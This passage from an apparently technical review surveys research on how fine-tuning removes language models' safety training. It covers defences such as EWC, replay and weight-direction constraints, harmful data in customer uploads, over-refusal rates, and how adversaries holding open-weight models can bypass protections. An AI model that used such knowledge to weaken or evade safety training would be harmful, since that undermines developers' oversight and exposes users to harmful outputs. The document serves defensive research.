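| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Model merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Distillation | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
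| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

EWC and model merging, which work on the weights alone, left the highest rates of harmful responses on the maths and code tasks. Every method that used stored safety examples kept the rate below 2%, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A provider that did the safety training already has such examples, so it gains little from EWC not needing them during fine-tuning.

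The alternatives are less dependable than they appear in the table. Bach and colleagues tried a penalty related to distillation, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to the safe model's, but it barely helped any of their three models. Mixing safety examples into the customer's data can also fail. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered a Llama-2 chat model's harmful-response rate from 20.8% to 13.6% after training on maths, but raised Qwen2.5's from 3.6% to 6.7% and Gemma-2's from 5.4% to 8.5%.

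### Harmful examples in the customer's data

Alssum and colleagues then made a tenth of the customer's data harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning now gave harmful-response rates of 76.7% for maths, 86.9% for code and 78.3% for film reviews, which had done little damage on their own.

EWC was not among the methods carried forward to this test, so the experiment gives no evidence about how it copes with harmful data. Dark experience replay kept the rates low, at 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% on the three tasks. Plain replay of safety examples gave 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2%, so storing the scores as well as the words seems to have helped. With only 50 stored examples, dark experience replay kept the rate on the maths task at 3.5%. It also worked on two other models fine-tuned on maths, giving rates of 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with about 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

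Gradient projection did worse when the data included harmful examples than when it was harmless, with rates between 6.8% and 16.6%. Alssum and colleagues say this is because the harmful examples directly conflict with the stored refusals.

Distillation appeared unaffected when 10% of the data was harmful, but its three harmful-response rates are identical to those reported for harmless data, which may be a copying error. When 20% of the data was harmful, distillation failed, and its harmful-response rate on the maths task jumped to 55.6%. With dark experience replay, that rate was 3.5% when 20% of the data was harmful and 4.8% when 30% was. Distillation compares the two models only on the customer's data, whereas dark experience replay keeps returning to the original refusals, whatever that data contains.

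These tests used undisguised harmful examples. A customer who knew how the defence worked might write examples that did more damage, and the experiment does not measure how much more.

### Refusing too much

A model can score well on harmful prompts by refusing too readily, a fault called over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer program because of the word "kill". Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal in the models whose training data was one-tenth harmful, using three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

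After dark experience replay, the model refused 14.4% of these prompts on the maths task, 8.9% on film reviews and 16.1% on code. With Lisa, a rival method that alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, the rates were 18.0%, 8.5% and 23.5%. The rate was 3.0% or less for distillation and about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning, where it was low because the model answers nearly everything. The prompts are deliberately misleading, so in everyday use the model would wrongly refuse a much smaller share of requests. The problem could still be serious for customers in medicine or computer security, whose ordinary questions often sound alarming.

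The provider might be able to reduce refusals of harmless prompts. Alssum and colleagues describe the store for dark experience replay as holding only harmful prompts and refusals, although half the original safety training consisted of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Storing some of those as well would train the model to keep answering them, but the researchers did not test this.

### Protecting directions rather than single weights

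EWC assigns importance to each weight separately, but safety may depend on combinations of weights. Three later methods are meant to find the combinations that matter.

AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, introduced in August 2025, is the closest to EWC. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves an original matrix of weights $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $\Delta W = AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. The method calculates the Fisher information as a full matrix $F$, finds the directions in which the loss is most sensitive, and separates out $\Delta W_A$, the part of the correction that lies along them. It then adds the penalty

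$$\lambda_A \lVert F^{1/2}\,\Delta W_A \rVert^2$$

This is the EWC penalty applied to directions instead of single weights, and the paper compares it to synaptic consolidation. Additional penalties stabilize the rest of the correction and discourage overlap between the two parts.

Das and colleagues report that the method reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning, while task performance stayed about the same. They tested one Llama 3 model and did not include EWC in the main comparison. EWC calculates importance from the old task, but they define $F$ by the loss on the new one, so their method could restrict the directions that the customer's task needs. To support this choice, they report that even small movements along these directions made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts. Their safety test pairs harmful prompts with plain general-knowledge questions,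 such as who discovered penicillin, which are unlikely to reveal over-refusal.

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed changing the coordinates that describe the weights before deciding which to protect. A small case shows the idea. Suppose a unit in the network has two inputs that always take the same value $h$ when the model is refusing. Its output is then

$$w_1 h + w_2 h = (w_1 + w_2)\,h$$

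and only the sum of the two weights matters for safety. Freezing $w_1$ does not protect the sum, because $w_2$ can still change it, while freezing both weights stops all learning. But the same two weights can also be described by

$$a = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Freezing $a$ now preserves the refusal completely, and $b$ remains free for the customer's task.

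The full method, WSR-Tune, finds new coordinates for each layer from its inputs on safety examples. It then measures how strongly the safety loss responds to each new coordinate and freezes the most important 10%. The separation is only partial in a real model. On examples the method had not used, the frozen coordinates accounted for 53% of the layers' input activity on safety prompts, up from 32% without the change of coordinates. They also accounted for 36% of the activity on maths problems.

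The benefit of the new coordinates varied widely between models. In the Llama-2 chat model trained on maths, the harmful-response rate was 20.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% when Kim and colleagues froze the most important tenth of the original weights, and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Most of that reduction came from freezing. Maths accuracy under the three methods was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0%. In another safety-trained version of Llama-2, the harmful-response rates were 53.8%, 34.0% and 14.7%, so the new coordinates mattered much more. Adding WSR-Tune to plain replay of safety examples also lowered the chat model's harmful-response rate, from 13.6% to 9.5%. The main comparison included eight rival methods, but not EWC.

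Two of those rival methods freeze a small set of "safety neurons", and this selective protection can backfire badly. Llama-3.1 gave harmful responses 9.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and about 55% of the time when the safety neurons were frozen. The team chose learning rates separately for each method, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a provider should not assume that freezing some safety-related weights is harmless.

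### Constraining activations as well as weights

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that protecting weights is not enough. A layer multiplies its input $h$ by its weights $W$, so after fine-tuning the result changes by roughly

$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$$

where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original weights and input. Holding this layer's weights still removes the second term, but the input may change because earlier layers have changed. Holding the internal activity still on a set of test prompts does not stop altered weights from behaving differently on other prompts. The first half of the argument applies only when some weights remain free, since a network with no changed weights would process every prompt exactly as before. In practice some always are free, or the model could not learn.

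Their method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), limits both. For the weights, it records the inputs $X$ that reach certain layers while the safe model refuses harmful prompts, and allows only changes for which

$$\Delta W\,X \approx 0$$

so that on those prompts each layer would turn the same inputs into the same outputs. For the activations, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into many separate features, few of them active at once. The trainer picks out 100 features linked to refusal, runs harmful prompts through the model during fine-tuning, and penalises any change in those features. This second constraint resembles dark experience replay, but it preserves internal features instead of output scores.

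Averaged over film reviews, news classification and maths, CWAC lowered the harmful-response rate of Llama-2-7B from 52.5% to 10.8%, with no loss of accuracy. It did less well on Mistral-7B, where the rate fell from 64.5% to 24.2%. When half the film-review data was harmful, the rate for Llama-2-7B was 30.8% with CWAC and 82.0% without it. Peng and colleagues did not compare CWAC with EWC or measure over-refusal.

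They also tried each constraint alone, and the results only partly support the claim that a trainer needs both. The combination was clearly safer on Llama-3 and Gemma-2. On Mistral-7B, the weight constraint alone gave a lower average rate (19.3%) than the two together (23.8%), but the combination was more accurate on the tasks.

Absolute harmful-response rates from different papers are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B chat model on the same collection of harmless maths problems, but the first team measured a rate of 52% and the second measured 21%. When Kim and colleagues made harmful requests directly, without rewording them to get round the model's refusals, it refused every one. The two teams used different prompts, training settings and ways of judging a response. Comparisons between methods within one experiment are more informative,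 but no experiment has yet compared EWC, dark experience replay and the three newer methods with one another.

### Choosing the data instead

A provider can also leave the weights unconstrained and drop the training examples that do the most damage to safety. Bach and colleagues calculate the size of the gradient that each example produces. Very large gradients tended to come from tasks with short answers, where the safe model's usual wordy reply is far from the one the customer wants. Their method skips these examples and trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

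This method is the only one of the later methods compared directly with EWC, and it did better on all three models. The harmful-response rate was 10.2% for Qwen2.5 (17.4% with EWC), 18.3% for Llama-3.1 (40.2%) and 6.0% for Qwen3 (14.1%). Part of the gain probably comes from training on less data, because choosing examples at random also lowered the rate for Llama-3.1, from 44.2% to 31.9%. The selection needs about 51% more computing. It also assumes that the data is harmless, and Bach and colleagues did not test it against a customer who uploaded harmful examples.

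### Who can use these methods

These methods suit hosted fine-tuning best, because the provider has the safety examples and runs every step. They can add little training time. CWAC, for example, added less than 10%, after a one-off preparation of about seven hours.

People who download a model for an honest purpose could also benefit from these methods, but for most of these methods the developer would have to publish safety examples, importance weights or a list of protected directions along with the model's weights. Filtering by gradient size is easier to adopt because it needs only the model and the user's own data.

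The experiments say little about a determined person who holds the weights, since that person can simply leave the protective steps out.

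## Why fine-tuning disturbs safety so easily

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model on widely used collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers, then tested the models on 330 harmful requests. They counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five grades. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate rose from about 5% to 32% with one collection and 24% with another. Llama-2's rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%.

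Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that the new data might have taught them to be helpful at the expense of being harmless. The second explanation is plausible for data made up of instructions that the model always obeys, but less so for maths problems, which also did great damage in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues. Adding safety examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data reduced the rate from 32% to about 20%, still well above where it began.

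Researchers have since mostly pursued three explanations: that safety depends on too small a part of the model, that the path of training bends towards that part, and that models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining.

### A few weights and a few words

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Only about 3% of the weights fit this description. When the team disabled them, the model went from refusing every harmful test request to answering more than 90% of them, while its average accuracy on general tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%.

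However, some of the weights that mattered most for refusals also mattered for ordinary tasks. When the team disabled the most important refusal weights without first excluding these shared weights, accuracy fell to about 35%. The 3% are therefore the part of the safety mechanism that someone can remove with little loss of accuracy, and other weights also contribute to refusals.

Freezing the few weights that safety seems to depend on mostly failed to protect it when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data. In the lightest of three fine-tuning runs, freezing about two thirds of the safety-critical weights lowered the harmful-response rate from 53% to 23%. In the heaviest run, the rate was 94% without freezing and 89% with it. The team suggests that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the frozen weights.

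Freezing worked better in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, but with diminishing returns. In one version of Llama-2, freezing 10% of the weights reduced the harmful-response rate to 34%, freezing 30% reduced it to 21%, and freezing 50% reduced it only to 18%. Finding the weights that matter before fine-tuning is evidently not enough, because changes to the unfrozen weights can alter the effect of the frozen ones.

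Safety is also concentrated in the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the Llama-2 chat model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, begin its replies with a short apology and refusal, its harmful-response rate fell from 69% to 2%. After pretraining, the model already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve a great deal by changing only the opening.

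A little arithmetic shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

$$P(\text{reply}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

If safety training reduces the probability of a harmful opening to 0.001 but leaves the probability of continuing it at 0.9, the full harmful reply has a probability of 0.0009. If later training raises the first probability to 0.5, the reply's probability rises to 0.45, even though the second is still 0.9. Safety training seldom lowers the second probability because its examples rarely show a reply that starts badly and then turns into a refusal.

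Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions and found that their predictions differed mainly at the first few tokens of a response. Fine-tuning on harmful data also changed the predictions for those tokens most. The team therefore designed a training objective that strongly limits changes to predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly limits changes to the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-2's harmful-response rate was 4.6% with this objective, compared with 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless data for summarising conversations, the rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. On maths, where ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage to safety, the new objective gave an accuracy of 37.4%, compared with 41.7%. Like the methods for hosted fine-tuning, this one works only if the trainer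 chooses to use it.

Safety training can be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method, including far into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful text from harmless text more clearly as a reply goes on. A model with shallow safety may therefore still detect harm deep into a reply but fail to act on it, in which case the shallow part would be the link between detecting harm and refusing.

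### Why harmless training can bend towards danger

If only a few directions of change in the weights affect safety, harmless fine-tuning should miss them. On average, a random direction in a space of $n$ weights has a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length within any chosen set of $d$ dimensions. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that fraction is one ten-millionth.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance, because fine-tuning is not random and does not move in a straight line. They prove that safety must deteriorate if three conditions hold:

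- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number of directions account for nearly all the Fisher information for safety. Moving along them changes safe behaviour sharply, and moving along any other direction hardly matters.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning step is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so it looks harmless.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the direction that most reduces the fine-tuning loss turns towards the sensitive directions.

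A model with two weights shows how these combine. Let $w$ be a weight that the new task needs and $s$ a weight that safety depends on, both starting at 0. Suppose the safety loss is $\frac{1}{2} \times 100\,s^2$ and the loss on the new task is

$$L = -w - 0.1\,ws$$

At the start, changing $s$ does nothing for the task, so training moves only $w$. Once $w$ has grown, the term $0.1\,ws$ means that raising $s$ also reduces the task loss. If $w$ grows at a rate of about 1, then after time $t$ it has reached $t$, and training is pushing $s$ up at a rate of $0.1\,t$. Adding up that push over time gives

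$$s \approx 0.05\,t^2, \qquad \text{safety loss} \approx 50 \times (0.05\,t^2)^2 = 0.125\,t^4$$

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the loss by 16, from 0.008 at $t = 0.5$ to 0.125 at $t = 1$ and 2 at $t = 2$.

The general argument has the same form. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, and $\nabla g$ describes how that gradient changes from place to place, the weights early in training are approximately

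$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The second condition means that the first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions. The last term does have one, by the third condition, so the drift along these directions grows as $t^2$. Near $\theta^*$, the safety loss rises with the square of this drift, so it grows as $(t^2)^2 = t^4$.

If the first step had overlapped with the sensitive directions, the drift would have grown as $t$ and the loss as $t^2$, which is worse at the beginning. Fourth-power growth is almost imperceptible at first and then accelerates, so it fits reports of models that seem stable for a while and then fail quickly. It fits less well with models that become unsafe in the first steps of training, though Springer and colleagues also cite these as support.

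### Importance weights that go out of date

Curvature alone does not necessarily defeat EWC, because the penalty keeps pulling protected weights back toward their earlier values however the path bends. In the two-weight example, adding the EWC penalty $\frac{1}{2} \times 100\,s^2$ to the task loss would hold $s$ at about $0.001\,w$. When $w$ reached 2, $s$ would be about 0.002 instead of 0.2, and the safety loss would be 0.0002.

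However, the sensitive directions can move. EWC calculates the Fisher information once, at $\theta^*$, but Springer and colleagues point out that its size and main directions change as the weights do. If the sensitive direction in the example turned partly towards $w$, movement along $w$, which EWC does not penalize, would start to damage safety. The same objection applies to methods that find the safe directions once and keep every update within them.

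*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports measurements of such a change. Safety training left the Fisher information for refusals concentrated in few directions, but also made it much smaller overall. Harmless fine-tuning then raised it again in the last layers of the network. Importance weights calculated right after safety training would therefore be too low for some of the weights that later mattered most. This may be related to Liu and Chang's finding that common versions of EWC give little protection to whatever a network does with near certainty.

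A trainer could recalculate the importance weights from time to time while still pulling the parameters toward their original values. But the recalculation requires safety examples, and a trainer who has those could use replay instead.

### Testing the curvature theory

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models. They estimated the Fisher information from safe replies and found that a few directions did dominate it, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and gave each result an overlap score,

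$$\text{OS} = \Delta w^{\top} F\,\Delta w$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information, both compressed to a manageable size. A high score means the weights moved a long way in directions that matter for safety. A second model graded replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the overlap score mostly distinguished the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored like openly harmful data, and raised Llama's grade from 1.11 to 3.65 and 3.82 respectively. The main exception was a selection of ordinary instructions that scored much like harmless data but raised the grade to 3.70. Low overlap did not guarantee safety for Qwen either, since a set of maths problems raised its grade from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 it reached after the financial advice.

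The score did not track harm under low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher information does not cover. They also present the score as a way to judge risk in advance, but calculating it requires the finished weight changes, so a provider could use it to identify risk before a safety test but not before training.

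The mathematics is idealised too. It assumes that the original model is already perfect at the safety skill, that training takes infinitely small steps, and that fine-tuning is still in an early phase of unspecified length. The theorem is sound under these assumptions, but it does not prove that real models meet the third. The team did not measure curvature coupling, because that requires too much computation for models of this size, and the main experiments compare finished models instead of tracking safety loss over time. On a graph of safety loss against time with logarithmic axes, fourth-power growth would appear as a line with a slope of 4, and direct overlap as one with a slope of 2.

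The paper calls the loss of safety structurally inevitable under its conditions and says that all the fine-tuning runs increased harmfulness. Yet two of Llama's LoRA runs on harmless data ended with a grade of 1.10, almost the same as before fine-tuning. A good theory should also explain why some fine-tuning on harmless data does no measurable damage.

### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability $\frac{1}{2}$ takes one bit and one with probability $\frac{1}{8}$ takes three. Training a model to predict its data is therefore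 the same as training it to store the data in as few bits as possible.

A model of limited size cannot compress all its training data equally well. It saves the most bits by fitting the largest body of data closely, even at the expense of a small one. Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the safety data, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the safety data about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

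They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further:

$$F \propto |D_i|\,\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, which acts as the stiffness of its spring, and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved away from that dataset.

A serious limitation of the proof is that it describes a model that compresses all the datasets together, whereas real models train on them one after another. A network trained in sequence usually retains the newest data best, like the network that forgot 0s and 1s while learning 2s and 3s. The proof cannot show whether the size of the datasets or the order of training matters more, so the case for elasticity depends on experiments.

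In one of these, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones, and later versions on the replies of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier replies gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2419 against 0.2439, and the loss may have been lower only because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

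Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on fewer unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These experiments all used data that directly opposed the safety training, so they do not show how fine-tuning on harmless data would affect safety.

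The steeper fall is to be expected. When a model chooses only between refusing, with probability $p$, and answering, each training step on an example of answering lowers the log-odds of refusal by an amount proportional to $p$. The log-odds therefore fall faster at first for a model that refuses 99% of the time than for one that refuses 60% of the time. But the first model starts so much higher that it would take about seven and a half times as many steps to reach 50%, and it would remain the safer of the two throughout. Simple learning of this kind therefore cannot explain why the models with more safety training ended up less safe.

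### Repetition and variety

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the test with newer models and varied the length of safety training. Fine-tuning on unsafe data quickly returned the models to their starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Extra safety training did not help, but it also did not make matters worse, as it had in Ji and colleagues' test. In the cascade and beaker models of a synapse, repetition makes a memory harder to overwrite, but an ordinary model weight has no hidden state to record the repetition.

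Variety did help. Huang and colleagues derive a formula in which one part, the rebound force, depends only on the model's present behaviour. In its simplest form it is

$$-p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of a safe reply, the $a_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token among safe replies, and the $b_i$ are the same for unsafe ones. If every safe reply uses the same token, the first sum is 1. If safe replies are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$, and the pull away from safety is a tenth as strong. A model that nearly always refuses in the same two phrases would be especially easy to disturb.

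To test this, the team trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to replies in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets became less safe and, when compared at the same level of safety, lost it faster. This held whether the later training data were harmless instructions or unsafe ones, which fills a gap in the earlier work. The team could not measure the forces in a large model, so the results agree with the formula but do not directly confirm it.

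Bach and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on harmless instructions moves models back towards their pretrained state. They compared training on the fifth of the examples with the largest gradients to training on a fifth from the middle of the range. The large-gradient examples left Qwen2.5's predictions closer to those of its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the mid-range examples) and further from those of its safe version (0.25, compared with 0.17). Llama-3.1 shifted in the same direction, but after training on the large-gradient examples it was still much closer to its safe version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). The gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights, and only in the last layer. Harmless data may push a model towards its pretrained state, but Llama-3.1 moved only a small part of the way.

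### How the explanations fit together

These accounts mostly explain different things, so all of them could be true of the same model. Concentration explains why a small change can do so much damage, curvature explains how harmless training could cause that change, and elasticity explains why the model then returns to older behaviour.

These accounts disagree in places. Springer and colleagues describe safety as lying in sharply curved directions, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that curvature was unusually low after safety training and rose only after harmless fine-tuning. Curvature coupling matters most when the new data do not initially conflict with safety, yet the harmless examples that did the most damage in Bach and colleagues' experiments produced large gradients from the start. If those gradients already overlap with the directions that safety depends on, curvature coupling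 is not needed to explain the damage.

### A recent memory or a suppressed one?

Safety training might resemble a recent memory in animals, which later learning can overwrite before it has consolidated, or it might resemble fear extinction, which leaves the original fear intact. None of these papers on language models compares safety training to extinction, so that comparison is only an analogy. Still, the two possibilities lead to different expectations.

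When later fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, the model usually gives fluent, relevant answers to harmful requests, using abilities from pretraining that safety training never removed. We would expect this if safety training suppresses older behaviour. If fine-tuning merely overwrote a recent memory, the model might respond in many different ways.

Relearning safety also resembles relearning extinction. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until safety was back at its original level, and then repeated the safety training. The more safety training a model had received the first time, the faster it became safe again. Extinction was likewise faster the second time in Quirk's rats. In both cases, some of the safety learning survived without showing in behaviour. A provider could therefore give customers' models a short round of safety training after fine-tuning,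 but the models would be unprotected until then.

Other evidence favours the comparison with a recent memory. Huang and colleagues also trained models to misbehave and found that a few steps of harmless training largely reversed it. The misbehaviour was just as fragile as safety training, even though teaching it had not suppressed an older tendency to misbehave. Safety training may therefore be fragile partly because it is a small amount of training added late. The analogy with extinction is also limited, because *ConFER* (2024), a computational model of fear learning, predicts an almost complete return of fear 21 days after extinction, whereas a language model in storage does not change with time.

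Safety training therefore seems to share the weaknesses of both. EWC and related methods address the weakness of a recent memory by making new learning harder to overwrite, but they leave the older behaviour in place, and it can return if the protection fails. *ConFER* predicts that fear returns less than half as strongly if the animal learns to associate the signal with something good. A developer might similarly train a model to give a useful safe answer instead of a bare refusal. Teaching safety during pretraining is a more direct remedy, because the model would then have less unsafe behaviour to return to.

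## What changes when an adversary runs the training

An adversary who downloads an open-weight model chooses both the data and the training program, and can leave out replay, importance penalties and every other protective step. The hope that synaptic consolidation could still help against this person rests on an argument from brains to model files, with four premises:

1. Losing safety training is a kind of forgetting.
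2. Protection travels with the thing it protects, as a synapse's resistance to change does.
3. Protection against accidental change also stops deliberate change.
4. A protected model can still learn what honest users want to teach it.

### Forgetting and contradiction

Accidental loss of safety looks like forgetting. The fine-tuning loss contains no term for safety, just as the loss on 2s and 3s contained none for 0s and 1s. Replay also works well, as we would expect if the model were forgetting. *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (2024) describes a closely related problem to continual learning, in which developers try to preserve safety features they have already tested while they improve a model.

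Forgetting is a poorer description when the new data contradict the old behaviour. Take a model that refuses a certain request with probability $p$ and otherwise answers it. Its losses on a safety example and on a harmful example are

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\ln p, \qquad L_{\text{harm}} = -\ln(1-p)$$

No refusal probability $p$ makes both losses small. At $p = 0.99$ the safety loss is 0.01 and the harmful loss is 4.6. Their sum is lowest at $p = \frac{1}{2}$, where each is 0.69. A method that keeps the safety loss low here has stopped the model from learning the new data, which researchers in continual learning would normally count as a failure.

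Someone also has to decide whether earlier or later training should prevail when they conflict. A person who moves house should stop giving out the old address, and protecting that memory too strongly would make this harder. It is impossible to tell from the training examples alone whether the later set is a correction or an attack. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can favour the safety training and choose a training method accordingly, but an adversary will favour the later training.

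### Who owns the learning rule

Zenke and Laborieux describe a biological synapse as a complex dynamical system. The chemistry that maintains its strength also governs how that strength will change, so the learning rule and the stored memory are parts of one physical object. An experimenter can't simply choose a different learning rule for a mouse. The experimenters who erased memories had to act on the synapses directly, with light or drugs.

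An artificial network's weights are stored in a file, but its learning rule is part of the training program, which runs on the computer of whoever does the training. The EWC penalty and SynGAP's rescaling of each update are both part of that program. A developer could publish the old values and importance weights along with the model, tripling the quantity of numbers, but an ordinary training program would not use them.

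Copying the synapse more faithfully would not stop an adversary. Suppose a developer published a model in which every weight came with a row of Benna and Fusi's beakers, filled by long safety training. Liquid would flow back into the first beaker only if the training program simulated the flow, and an adversary could leave that step out. In a brain, chemistry carries out the equivalent process automatically.

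*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) draws the same distinction. It notes that continual-learning methods act during the later training, and instead proposes making the original model robust to whatever fine-tuning follows. The table shows where different kinds of protection are located.

| Protection | Where it resides | What someone must do to escape it |
|---|---|---|
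| A synapse's resistance to change | In the synapse | Intervene physically |
| EWC, SynGAP | In the training program | Use another program |
| Replay of safety examples | In the training data | Leave the examples out |
| Resistance built in before release | In the published weights | Overcome it by changing the weights |
| Control by a host or a locked chip | In the machine that runs the training | Obtain the weights in usable form |

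With open-weight models, then, the second premise fails for EWC and similar methods. It can hold only for protection that a developer builds into the weights.

### Accidents and attacks

Everyday experience is varied, and most of it has nothing to do with any particular memory. An adversary's training data, however, can push against refusals at every step, and even a deeply consolidated cascade synapse eventually changes under such consistent pressure. EWC with a fixed penalty for moving weights away from their old values would keep resisting, but that penalty is part of the original training program, which the adversary has discarded.

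*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "safety regime" from a "security regime". In the safety regime there is no adversary, and resistance to training helps prevent accidents. In the security regime, motivated people with varying skill and money are trying to defeat that resistance. A method that does well in the safety regime can be nearly worthless in the security regime.

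One reason is that an adversary can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a fine-tuning run has a 1% chance of removing a safeguard without ruining the model. An honest user who fine-tunes once will probably never notice the weakness. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attacks are not independent of one another, because the adversary may learn from each failure, or one strong defence may defeat them all for the same reason. But the adversary loses only time and computing when an attack fails, and can start again from a copy of the original file, whereas an experimenter who damages a mouse's brain has no copy to go back to. Average results over typical fine-tuning runs are therefore the wrong measure of security, and Hossain and colleagues rightly look for the worst result that a range of attacks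 can produce.

### Making harmful learning slow

A published weight has no hidden state, but a developer can still change how easily a model learns without changing what it does. Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and training is fast from some and slow from others. Choosing a slow one is the closest equivalent to metaplasticity in a published model. In metaplasticity, two synapses of equal strength can differ in how readily they change.

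The speed of training depends on the curvature of the loss. Take one weight $\theta$ whose best value for the new task is $\theta^*$, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}L(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, where $L$ is the curvature. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is $\eta$, a single step of training gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta^* = (1 - \eta L)(\theta - \theta^*)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, each step shrinks the distance to the best value by 10%. With $L = 100$, each step overshoots and leaves the weight nine times as far away on the other side, so the model soon breaks down. Training is stable only if $\eta$ is below $2/L$.

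A large model's loss curves sharply in some directions and is nearly flat in others, but a simple training program uses one learning rate for all of them. If the sharpest curvature is a million, the learning rate must stay below two millionths to keep training stable. At one millionth, a direction with a curvature of 1 needs about 693,000 steps to get halfway to its best value. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so updates this small can be lost to rounding.

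Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways of slowing training before settling on curvature. The developer could leave the model at a poor solution that training cannot escape, but such solutions are rare in large networks and computationally infeasible to find. The developer could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance had failed.

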